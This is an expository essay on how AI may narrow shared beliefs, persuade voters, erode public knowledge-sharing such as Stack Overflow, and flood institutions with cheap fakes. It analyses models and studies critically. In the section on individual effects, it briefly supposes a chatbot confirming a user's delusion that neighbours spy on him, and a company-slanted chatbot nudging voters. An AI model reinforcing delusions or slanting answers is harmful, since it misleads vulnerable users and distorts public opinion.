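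Less variety can do harm even when the shared source is good. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that many decision-makers using one algorithm can do worse overall, even though it makes each of them more accurate in isolation. If every employer screens applicants with the same software, for example, an applicant it wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere. However, people ask different questions, use different systems and sometimes distrust the answers, which Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect to weaken convergence.

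They also point out that nobody has studied what happens when future models learn from the narrowed output. Even if developers filtered every AI-written page out of their training data, it would still include text from people whose writing and choices AI had already influenced.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that this loop will eventually fix false beliefs in place. In their model, unlike the AI aggregator model of the previous section, people keep getting new evidence. Each of *n* people repeatedly measures an unknown quantity and reports a belief to an AI. The AI combines the reports and sends back the result, which people treat as independent evidence even though it contains their own earlier reports. The loop gain is

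*g* = *n* × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂

where *λ*₁ is the weight the AI gives each person's report and *λ*₂ is the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. They prove that everyone's belief approaches the truth if *g* is at most 1, and that it practically never does if *g* is higher. With the valley's 300 residents, weights of just 0.06 are enough, since 300 × 0.06 × 0.06 = 1.08.

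Above the threshold, recycled evidence multiplies each round while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. The earliest measurements are recycled most often, so they come to outweigh everything learned later, and people grow more and more confident.

However, "false" here means only "not exactly right". The model's equations imply that at a gain of 1.08, the final belief contains as much information as about 52 full rounds of measurement. For 300 people with independent errors, that is more than 15,000 measurements, so the valley would lock in an answer very close to the truth. Lock-in is harmful if the early evidence misled everyone in the same way, or if the wells become contaminated later and new measurements no longer affect the belief.

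The low threshold also depends on the AI treating 300 reports as many separate pieces of evidence. If it detected that people were largely repeating its own answers, it could count them as one report. Then *λ*₁ would be 1/300, and *g* would exceed 1 only if people trusted the AI's reports more than their own measurements.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played members of the public. The copies debated questions from an internet forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young, by consulting an "authority" that summarised all their opinions. In all four debates, opinions ended up bunched near one end of the scale. But the simulated people received no new evidence and were all the same model, so the bunching may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

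The study's real-world data come from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. The study measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. Among the heaviest users, all six versions of the analysis linked updates to less variety, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not.

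The researchers call this early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. A feedback loop could explain them, but an update changes many things besides how recently a model has learned from its users, including what people find it useful for. The drops would also appear if each new model attracted a narrower range of questions.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to test, because researchers can choose the target and assign people at random. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points more than a neutral chat did. Ordinary people managed 5 points, professional canvassers 7 and elite debaters 8. Some of the debaters spent eight hours studying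 the AI that had beaten them, and then reached 10 points.

The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. People could barely tell when a partner had told them falsehoods, so their own judgment did little to protect them.

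AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate. Out of a £1 bonus, people who talked to an AI gave Save the Children 21p more than people who had a neutral chat, while those who talked to a professional canvasser gave 7p more. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

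Most of the persuasive effect fades. In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on donations when they tested again after about four and a half months.

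Warnings also help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested telling people beforehand that a chatbot is meant to persuade them and letting them read its instructions. This reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the 60 issues, while a plain label did little.

### From individuals to a society

If one voter in ten had a conversation as persuasive as those in the Hackenburg experiments, all for the same side, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 1.3 points that day. Some months later, it would be 0.2 points from where it started. Even one in ten may be too high, because the participants were paid to concentrate for 15 minutes. Rival campaigns can use the same systems, and their efforts would partly cancel out.

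This calculation assumes that voters never discuss the matter with each other. Conversation could spread an effect to people who have never used a chatbot, or it could dilute the effect, because most of the people a chatbot user talks to have heard something else. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment, bias grew when it passed through a neural network but not when it passed through people. This is some evidence for dilution, though the participants were strangers judging faces.

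The lock-in model implies the opposite. Its users do not talk to one another, and adding links between them can only raise the gain. The theorem holds even without an AI. If everyone in the valley gives a weight of 0.25 to each of five friends, the gain is 1.25, and the valley is locked in even without a chatbot. Yet people eventually stopped believing that the sun goes round the earth, one of the paper's own examples of a false belief a population can settle on. So real people must be doing something the model leaves out. They may, for instance, recognise their own opinions when a neighbour repeats them. That is harder with a chatbot, because its answer does not show which people it learned from.

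Individual effects also have to point the same way to add up. A chatbot that confirms a man's belief that his neighbours are spying on him may ruin his life, but the next user's delusion will be about something else, so the two won't combine to shift public opinion. A slight slant in a widely used model, by contrast, would push everyone who asks about the subject in the same direction. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies that build these systems can decide which positions the systems will argue for. If a company slanted its chatbot's answers on housing and moved every voter by one point, the shift across the electorate would be about five times the lasting effect of the intense conversations with one voter in ten. Someone reading the transcripts one at a time might notice nothing unusual.

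## Why people may stop adding to shared knowledge

A beekeeper whose bees are dying needs to know what is wrong with her hive and which treatments still work, because mites evolve resistance. She learns about both by trying things out. She cares most about her own hive, but what she tells the local association about the treatments helps other beekeepers too. If an app could diagnose the hive from a photograph, she would have less reason to investigate, and the association would hear less from her.

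*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In the model, accurate AI advice improves people's decisions at first but can leave everyone worse off in the long run, because people do less of the learning that replenishes shared knowledge. In the worst case, shared knowledge disappears entirely, an outcome called knowledge collapse. Unlike the loops in the previous two sections, this one does not require error, flattery or bias, and it can arise even when each person is right to take the AI's advice.

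### The knowledge-collapse model

Each person in the model has to estimate two quantities. General knowledge is knowledge of the one that is the same for everybody and drifts a little at random each period, like the mites' resistance. Context-specific knowledge is knowledge of the one that belongs to one person at one moment, like the state of a hive. Context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, since an exact count of the mites doesn't help a beekeeper who doesn't know what kills them.

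People choose how much effort to put into learning. A person's effort improves her estimate of her own situation and also produces a little general knowledge, which goes into a pool that later generations inherit. Her contribution to the pool is too small to affect her own result, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. Economists call such an effect on other people an externality. When an AI gives her an estimate of her own situation, but no general knowledge, she has less reason to learn, so she makes less effort and adds less to the pool.

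The stock of general knowledge, *X*, is the precision of the best shared estimate, meaning one divided by its variance. It changes each period according to

*X*(*t* + 1) = 1 / (*v* + 1/(*X*(*t*) + *kE*(*t*)))

where *E* is the total effort of everyone who shares the pool, *k* is how much each unit of effort reveals, and *v* is the variance that a changing world adds. Because of *v*, knowledge goes stale unless people keep renewing it.

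More general knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, since a beekeeper who knows what kills mites gains more from checking her hives for them. A loss of general knowledge therefore reduces effort, which causes a further loss. Whether this loop can end in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%. The critical value is 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

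The threshold of 4 comes from the case where knowledge is almost gone. If *X* then falls to a quarter of its level, the chance of a good general estimate halves, because it varies with the square root of *X*, and the reward for effort halves too. With an elasticity of *ε*, effort falls by a factor of 2 to the power *ε*. The effort needed to keep the stock steady falls by a factor of 16, or 2⁴, because the loss to a changing world is proportional to *X*². The stock therefore shrinks towards zero if *ε* is above 4, because effort falls faster than the need for it, while people still do enough to rebuild the stock if *ε* is below 4.

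Below 4, there is no trap. More accurate AI still lowers the long-run stock of shared knowledge, but the stock approaches zero only as accuracy grows without limit. Above 4, a society can settle at either a high stock or zero, with a tipping point in between. More accurate AI lowers the high stock and raises the tipping point until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, the stock falls to zero wherever it started.

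### How the stock tips

A simpler equation, which is not the authors' own, shows the same behaviour. Let *G* be the stock of knowledge and *a* the accuracy of AI, both between 0 and 1. Each year, *G* moves part of the way towards the current level of effort, which is

(1 − *a*)*G*² / (*G*² + 0.04)

The stock stops changing where effort equals *G*, which happens at *G* = 0 and wherever *G*² − (1 − *a*)*G* + 0.04 = 0.

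| AI accuracy *a* | Tipping point | Stable stock above it | Loop gain at that stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Above 0.6 | None | None, only *G* = 0 remains | – |

At an AI accuracy of 0.5, a knowledge stock of 0.11 grows to 0.40, while a stock of 0.09 falls to zero. The loop gain is the fraction of a small loss of knowledge that returns as lower effort. It reaches 1 at an accuracy of 0.6, where the tipping point, below which the stock falls to zero, meets the stable stock at 0.2. Raising AI accuracy from 0.59 to 0.61 therefore reduces the long-run stock from 0.25 to zero.

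The fall would be slow. If *G* closes a tenth of the gap each year, then at an accuracy of 0.65 it falls from 0.96 to 0.38 in 20 years and to 0.30 after another ten. Someone watching the figures would see the decline level off and might reasonably conclude that it was about to stop.

### The proposed limit on accuracy

In the full model, people's long-run welfare rises with the accuracy of AI up to a point, then falls. As advice improves, each further improvement adds less, while each loss of general knowledge hurts more. The proof needs a mild condition on how much people know about their own situation beforehand. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore propose that a regulator add random noise to AI advice once it becomes too accurate. If knowledge has already fallen below the tipping point, the regulator would first withhold the advice.

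The simpler equation shows why temporarily withholding the AI works. When the AI's accuracy is 0.5 and the stock of shared knowledge has fallen to 0.08, the stock keeps shrinking toward zero. Removing the AI lowers the tipping point to 0.04, so the stock starts to grow. Once the stock passes 0.10, the AI can safely be reintroduced.

The regulator would have little room for error. When very many people share a pool, the best accuracy is *ε*/(*ε* + 1) times the accuracy that causes collapse. Where collapse is a trap, *ε* is above 4, so the best accuracy is more than 80% of the level that causes collapse. Nobody knows either level for any real field.

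In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) also doubt that governments could enforce such a limit. No developer wants to make its product worse, and countries would have to agree on how to measure accuracy and check each other's systems. They think limits within a single profession are more realistic. Even then, a doctor would have to give today's patients worse advice than she could, for the sake of future patients.

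In the model, better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. But it's only a partial solution, because the AI accuracy a society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share a pool of knowledge. For large pools, doubling that accuracy means squaring the number of people, for example from a thousand to a million.

### Another claimed threshold

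Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, claim a different tipping point, a critical level of reliance on AI beyond which human skill and data quality degenerate. Their model tracks human cognitive capacity *H*, data quality *Q* and the capability of AI models *M*. Reliance, *u*, runs from 0 to 1. With the linear relations they use in their simulations, the equations are

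rate of change of *H* = *a*(1 − *u*) − *buH* + *r*₁

rate of change of *Q* = *cH* − *dαuM* + *r*₂

rate of change of *M* = *eQ* − *fβαuM* + *r*₃

The letters *a* to *f*, *α* and *β* are positive constants, so *a* no longer means accuracy. The three *r* terms stand for outside help, such as education, data curation and better model design.

Wu and colleagues say that the healthy equilibrium loses its stability at the critical level through a transcritical bifurcation, in which two equilibria meet and swap stability. But for any fixed *u* above zero, these equations are linear and have exactly one equilibrium, so this kind of bifurcation cannot occur.

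That equilibrium is also always stable. The test is whether small disturbances die away, which they do if every eigenvalue of the system has a negative real part. One eigenvalue is −*bu*. The other two are the roots of

*λ*² + *fβαuλ* + *edαu* = 0

Since both coefficients are positive, the two roots have a negative sum and a positive product, so their real parts are negative. This holds at every level of reliance above zero.

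The threshold they mark in their simulation is the point where long-run data quality changes most sharply as *u* increases. The equations make that quality equal to *K*/*u* plus a constant, where *K* does not depend on *u*. If every positive constant is 1 and there is no outside help, quality is 1/*u* − 1, which is 9 at *u* = 0.1, 4 at 0.2 and 1 at 0.5. The curve is smooth and always steepest at the lowest *u* plotted. More reliance lowers skill and data quality in this model, but no level of reliance is critical.

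The equations also undercut one of the paper's remedies, better model design (*r*₃), which has no effect on the long-run value of *M* and lowers *Q*. To produce a real threshold, the equations would need another mechanism, such as people relying on AI more as their own skill declines. The knowledge-collapse model has a tipping point because effort responds to the stock of knowledge in this way.

### What happened to Stack Overflow

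The best evidence that people are contributing less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimated ChatGPT's effect by comparing weekly posts on Stack Overflow from January 2022 to May 2023 with those on four similar sites. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, where most users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics forums, chosen because ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics. Relative to these sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by 15% on average over the six months after ChatGPT's release, and by about 25% towards the end of that period.

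ChatGPT displaced more than bad or basic questions. The votes that posts received hardly changed. Posts fell by about a fifth among people who had posted between 1 and 100 times before, by 15% among those with more than 100 earlier posts, and by only 8% among first-time posters.

The number of questions on Stack Overflow has fallen far more since then. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), programmers asked 1.34 million questions in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025. In July 2026 they asked 1,442, down from a monthly peak of 207,204 in March 2014.

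The number of new questions on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT. Many users found the moderators hostile, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* describes programmers moving to chat groups on Discord and Telegram from about 2020. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* lists the 2023 moderators' strike as another factor and warns against attributing the whole decline to AI. But between 2016 and 2022, the annual number of new questions fell by only about 8% a year. At that rate, the site would have received over a million in 2025, nearly ten times the actual number.

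AI may have started most of this fall in Stack Overflow activity without directly causing all of it. When fewer people visit a site, fewer will see an answer, so experts have less reason to write one, and people with questions go elsewhere. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back on answers in particular, and suggest this as the reason. Stack Overflow has therefore probably passed a tipping point, but its decline doesn't necessarily mean that programmers know less.

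The questions that remain are harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI system grade 54,600 questions, mostly about the Python language, from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total to about 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Basic questions declined mainly on popular topics, where AI models had plenty of text to learn from. This is the pattern to expect if people stop asking each other questions that AI can answer.

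However, the number of advanced questions can fall even as their share rises. If those percentages held for the whole site, advanced questions would have dropped from about 200,000 in 2022 to under 60,000 in 2025. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs replace coders?* reports a study, with data up to 2023, in which questions combining topics for the first time rose by about 1,672 a month after ChatGPT appeared. By July 2026, the whole site received fewer questions than that a month, so the increase cannot have lasted.

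### Reddit and Wikipedia

Reddit's advice communities have not shown the decline in posts seen on Stack Overflow. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give practical advice, on matters such as law, medicine and computers, with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting. In the six months from December 2022, compared with the same months a year earlier, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5% relative to the hobby ones, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts increased too little to hide a larger decline in human-written ones.

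They then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Different types of community were already diverging fast enough to produce false "effects" as large as any published estimate. This is a good reason to doubt the exact figures of 15% and 25% for Stack Overflow, which come from comparing quite different sites. But this earlier divergence does much less to explain a fall of 92% in three years. The Reddit result describes ChatGPT's first months, when far fewer people used it and it was much less capable.

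People have clearly read Wikipedia less where ChatGPT could replace an article, but it is uncertain whether they have written less for it. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write encyclopedia entries from the titles of 2,206 popular articles created since 2020. They then compared articles that resembled the AI's version with articles that didn't, over the year before and the year after ChatGPT's launch.

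Among articles up to six months old, those that resembled ChatGPT's version fell behind the others by about 29,000 monthly views. They also fell behind by about seven monthly edits, but this result was only marginally significant, and there was no clear effect on edits for articles older than ten months. The gap opened mainly because activity rose on the articles that ChatGPT could not imitate, while activity on those that resembled its version barely changed.

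Acemoglu and colleagues cite this study, which two of them co-wrote, as a sign that both the reading and writing of articles have declined. The evidence for a decline in reading is much stronger, and that decline has continued. PPC Land reports that Wikipedia's human traffic fell 8% in a year. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors, since most editors start as readers, but it is too early for these data to show that.

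### Lost or moved

Suppose an update breaks a programmer's software and a chatbot helps her fix it. In 2015 she might have asked on Stack Overflow, and the next person with the problem would have found the answer there. If the fix was already in the manual, no knowledge has been lost. If it was new, she may post it in her company's internal notes, the chatbot's developer may train a later model on the conversation, or nobody else may ever learn of it. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by counting public questions.

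Stack Overflow argues that much of the knowledge has moved elsewhere. Responding to reports of its death, the company says that 64% of respondents to its 2026 survey visit less often for simple questions (reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). It now sells a system for companies to store their own knowledge and has opened a site where AI agents exchange solutions. The company has an interest in promoting this account, which may still be right.

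In the collapse model, moving knowledge from public to private hands can matter even if none of it is lost. The model divides society into "islands" that pool their knowledge separately, and smaller islands end up with less knowledge and tip into collapse more easily. Companies that each keep private notes are small islands. An AI developer that learns from everyone's conversations and passes the lessons on is more like one very large island, which should make collapse less likely. But as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, that developer then owns knowledge that used to be open to everyone, including its competitors.

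Kallel and El Louadi suggest two ways to tell whether people have stopped sharing knowledge or moved elsewhere. Researchers could persuade companies to share data about private channels, or they could follow several public sites at once to see whether people who leave one turn up on another. They also predict that AI advice will eventually get worse in fields where shared knowledge has declined. Checking this prediction would test their version of the theory, in which AI depends on shared knowledge. In the original equations, the accuracy of AI is fixed, and its advice becomes useless only because nobody knows enough to apply it.

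### Will people really stop?

The trap depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured and which Kallel and El Louadi consider the most important thing for researchers to measure next. The critical elasticity of 4 is high. Economists usually estimate that working hours change by less than 1% when pay changes by 1%, although it is easier to skip looking something up than to skip work. Licences, reputations and the risk of lawsuits also give doctors and engineers reasons to keep learning. If public contributions fall by only half the percentage that private effort does, the critical elasticity rises from 4 to 8. In many professions, then, gradual erosion seems more likely than a trap.

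The model also leaves out what people do with the time AI saves them. Our beekeeper might spend it on a careful trial of three treatments. If one beekeeper in ten did this, and each trial was as informative as ten ordinary reports, the association would lose nothing even if the other nine stopped reporting. AI can also turn rough notes into a clear public guide in a minute, so less effort produces more shared knowledge. Studies have found that AI saves time for customer-support staff and office workers, but have not shown whether they use that time to teach others.

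Another objection is that everyone in the model is the same. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that human societies have always included older people who put their effort into helping others rather than into their own next decision. Modern examples are retired engineers who maintain free software and senior doctors who write textbooks. AI advice doesn't remove their reasons to contribute, so shared knowledge never falls to zero.

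Even a few grandmothers can keep the stock of shared knowledge from falling to zero, but it takes a substantial number to keep it from being very low. Suppose they add a constant amount to effort in the simpler equation, and AI accuracy is 0.7, a level at which the stock would otherwise collapse. A contribution of 0.02 gives a long-run stock of only 0.024. A contribution of 0.1 gives 0.31, because it keeps enough knowledge in circulation to make other people's effort worthwhile.

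Contributors may also stop because fewer people ask for their help. A retired engineer who enjoys answering questions can't do so when nobody asks any. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports a University of Auckland study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors, which found that those with the highest reputations were leaving disproportionately and at an accelerating rate. Some may be writing elsewhere, but their dedication did not keep them on Stack Overflow.

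### When AI produces general knowledge itself

The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this its most vulnerable assumption and cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures biologists now use worldwide. Mathematics offers a stronger example. In 2026, AI models proved several conjectures that had been open for decades. These proofs add to general knowledge, and anyone can build on them.

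Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. In one extension of their model, AI pools people's knowledge better as its advice improves, and their conclusions hold as long as the pooling doesn't improve too quickly. In another, synthetic data from AI adds a constant amount of new general knowledge each period. This is mathematically similar to Robbins's grandmothers, in that the stock of general knowledge can no longer reach zero. More synthetic data raises the stock, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it.

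That reply holds only if AI's contribution to knowledge stays fixed while its advice improves. In practice, the same advances improve both, so a model that can prove new theorems is also better at helping a student with homework. If AI's discoveries grow fast enough, the stock of knowledge can rise even as human effort falls, which already looks plausible in mathematics.

The authors expect synthetic data to work best where a machine can check its own results, as in games and formal proofs. Elsewhere, it risks the model collapse described earlier. Code is also easy to check, so machines may be able to replace the knowledge people used to post on Stack Overflow, the clearest case of decline, more easily than most other kinds. But computation alone can't show whether this year's mites have become resistant to a treatment, because someone has to treat some bees, count the dead mites and share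 the result with other beekeepers.

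## How cheap fabrication weakens evidence and overloads checking

A beekeeper who finds that a mite treatment has stopped working can film the surviving mites and post the video on a beekeeping association's website. Other beekeepers can rely on it because people rarely have such a video when the treatment works. If anyone could fake one in a minute, an honest video would be much weaker evidence, and whoever runs the website would have many more videos to check.

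Fake text, images and video lead people to give less weight to genuine evidence of the same kind, and editors, courts and reviewers can receive more material than they can check. AI now makes convincing fakes cheaply enough to cause both problems on a larger scale. Either problem can occur even if few people believe any particular fake.

### What a video proves

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much fakes weaken a video as evidence. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 mayors have accepted a bribe. If genuine videos surface of 90% of the guilty mayors, and convincing fakes surface of 0.1% of the innocent ones, there will be 900 genuine videos and 99 fakes. A mayor who appears in one of these videos therefore has a 900 in 999 chance of being guilty, or about 90%.

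If fakes now surface for 10% of the honest mayors, there are 9,900 fakes alongside the same 900 genuine videos. The probability of guilt is then 900/10,800, or about 8%.

The weight of the evidence is how many times more likely the video is to appear if the event happened than if it didn't. This ratio falls from 900 to 9. The evidence loses most of its weight while fakes are still rare. When fakes surface for just 1% of honest mayors, the probability of guilt after a video appears is already slightly below half.

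Videos from three independent witnesses would raise the ratio to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 and the probability back to 88%. But three clips from unknown accounts may all come from one forger, just as web pages may copy one another.

Real viewers don't do these calculations, and no one knows the true rate of fakes. The rate also varies by subject, because far more people would want a fake of a Senate candidate than a fake of a mite.

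### The liar's dividend

When people know that fakes exist, a guilty politician can dismiss a real recording as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend in 2019. Genuine evidence can also lose its force even when nobody is lying. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake (a realistic AI fake) helped to spur a failed coup, according to *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024).

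Schiff and colleagues measured the liar's dividend in five experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real politician's scandal. Some then saw the politician claim that the story was fake, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by blaming opponents. When the scandal was reported in text, these claims raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations, respectively. In the first experiment, they cut the share of people who opposed the politician from 44% to about 33%. Support rose even among people who favored the other party.

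The claims helped against video in only one of four tests. That fits the arithmetic above, since video was much harder to fake than text when the experiments ran, between February 2021 and November 2022. The same arithmetic implies that the claims should have become more effective against video since then, so the result is weak reassurance now.

Two other findings make the liar's dividend look less alarming. Falsely calling a story fake worked better than apologising, but the experiments did not clearly show that it worked better than a simple denial, which has always been open to politicians. The false claims also generally did not reduce people's trust in the media, although each participant saw only one or two of them.

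### When checking can't keep up

Suppose a newspaper's verification desk can check an average of 100 clips a day. If clips arrive at random and some take longer to check than others, then by a standard queueing formula the average time from a clip's arrival to its clearance is 1/(100 − *arrivals*) days. That is a fiftieth of a day with 50 arrivals a day, a tenth of a day with 90 and a whole day with 99. Above 100, the backlog grows without limit, so a desk that is keeping up with 90 clips a day would fall further and further behind if it received 11 more each day.

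The staff will probably respond by checking each clip less carefully. More fakes will then get through, which will encourage senders to submit more, creating a reinforcing loop.

Peer review shows signs of the strain. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received about 19,500 papers for its 2026 meeting, up from about 11,600 a year earlier, though not all of the growth is due to AI. The company behind Pangram, an AI-text detector, ran it on all 75,800 reviews and classed 21% as fully AI-written. Authors had been promised the judgment of other researchers, and many probably did not get it, although an AI-written review may still be a good one.

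The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about filings with AI-fabricated material, mostly citations to cases that do not exist. It passed 500 entries before the end of 2025. The list includes only fakes that someone caught, so it shows the extra work for judges and opposing lawyers but not how many fakes they miss.

Fabricated material can get past several people before a newspaper prints it. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a syndicated summer reading list on which 10 of the 15 books did not exist. The writer had used AI without checking the result, and neither the syndicator nor the newspaper caught the fabrications.

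Fake comments were a problem for public consultations before chatbots. In 2017 a US regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net-neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic. In 2021, more than three years after the regulator's decision, New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. Simple software was enough to swamp the consultation, but its fakes were often repetitive. A language model can word each comment differently, which removes an easy way to spot fakes.

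These cases show that the volume of material has grown and that some checks have failed, but not how quickly a checker's error rate rises with volume, which the reinforcing loop depends on. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (Lahlou, 2025) argues that a similar loop operates across whole societies, in which overloaded institutions govern AI badly and badly governed AI adds to the overload. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. Growing volume also need not overwhelm institutions, because they can charge fees, limit submissions or use AI to sort them.

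Some checking has disappeared for reasons other than the volume of material to check. The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reports that Meta and X label some AI content but have replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users.

### AI advertising in the 2026 US midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the whole 2024 election cycle. It made repeated counts in 2026. The first two rows below come from its reports *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the later figures come from IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) and UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*.

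| Count | Ads found | Spending on them | Share of ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 27% |
| Final | Nearly 300 | $187 million | Under half |

The project finds ads partly by searching for disclaimers, so it is more likely to miss ads without one, and the true rate of disclosure was probably lower than these figures. However, some of the apparent decline may have come from the trackers getting better at spotting unlabelled ads.

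Campaigns & Elections' *Political Ad Spending Expected to Hit Nearly $11 Billion in 2026* reports a projection of $10.8 billion for the cycle, so even $187 million in AI ads would be only about 1.7% of the total. More than 90% of the AI ad money supported Republicans, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

Many of the ads were obvious jokes, such as one showing Democrats in a Trojan horse, but others were harder to classify. In Texas, a Republican committee made a lifelike video of the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico reading aloud social media posts he had written years before. The words were mostly his, but he never filmed the video, and the AI label was in small type in a corner. Another Talarico deepfake, from his opponent Ken Paxton, showed its AI label for only three seconds.

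Ordinary campaign material is even less likely to carry a label. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) covers websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. Detectors flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images as AI-generated. Only one AI disclosure appeared across all the websites, and none appeared in a sample of 505 posts with flagged images.

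The image figures may be too high. In a test on 340 images, half of them real, the researchers' detector wrongly flagged about one real image in ten. It flagged only 6.1% of campaign images, so its false alarm rate on those must have been lower than in the test, but nobody knows how much lower. Many of the 505 "undisclosed" images may therefore be ordinary photographs.

It is unclear whether the ads changed any votes. Strategists who spoke to NHPR saw no decisive effect, and many of the candidates the ads supported, including Paxton, lost. But those candidates might have lost by more without the ads. Finding out would require comparing voters who saw the ads with similar voters who did not.

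Experiments suggest that deepfakes can hurt a candidate. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes created false memories of invented scandals and in some cases cut people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%. But they were not consistently more effective than plain text. A disclaimer may not fully protect the target. Clark and Lewandowsky found in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* that deepfakes still influenced viewers who had been told the videos were fake.

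### The case that the fears are overstated

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that generative AI will change much less than people fear. Its first reason is that there was already more misinformation than anyone could read, and the number of people who want it limits its spread. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust, so an extra million false articles on sites they never visit make no difference to them.

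They make similar points about quality and personalisation. Producers of misinformation could already make it convincing enough for their audience, and a polished video can look less authentic than a shaky one. Targeting individuals requires data and advertising systems that generative AI does not improve, and most recipients ignore the message anyway. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay apply this argument to elections, where they think people are a greater concern than AI systems.

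The evidence from elections has mostly supported them. According to PolitiFact, AI did not play an outsized part in spreading misinformation in the 2024 US election, when people trying to deceive voters still relied mainly on older tricks such as images taken out of context. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on images from 187,778 posts. It flagged 7.9% of those on X as AI-generated, but these received only 0.5% of all views there, and the politically harmful ones received 0.1%.

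The point about personalisation has held up less well. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that a chatbot can shift opinions in one conversation, and it needs no advertising database because users tell it about themselves. The point about attention still holds, since the participants in those experiments were paid to concentrate.

Averages can also hide the most important cases. In Canada, realistic fabricated images were rarer than most other political fakes but drew more views. A 0.1% share of views would not rule out the possibility that one convincing fake on the night before a close vote could do more harm than thousands of memes.

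The sceptics' case is strongest against the claim that people will believe a flood of fakes. It is weaker against the liar's dividend, because people can doubt a real recording without ever having seen a deepfake. NHPR reports that 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms, so the public is already aware enough of deepfakes for a liar to dismiss a real recording as one.

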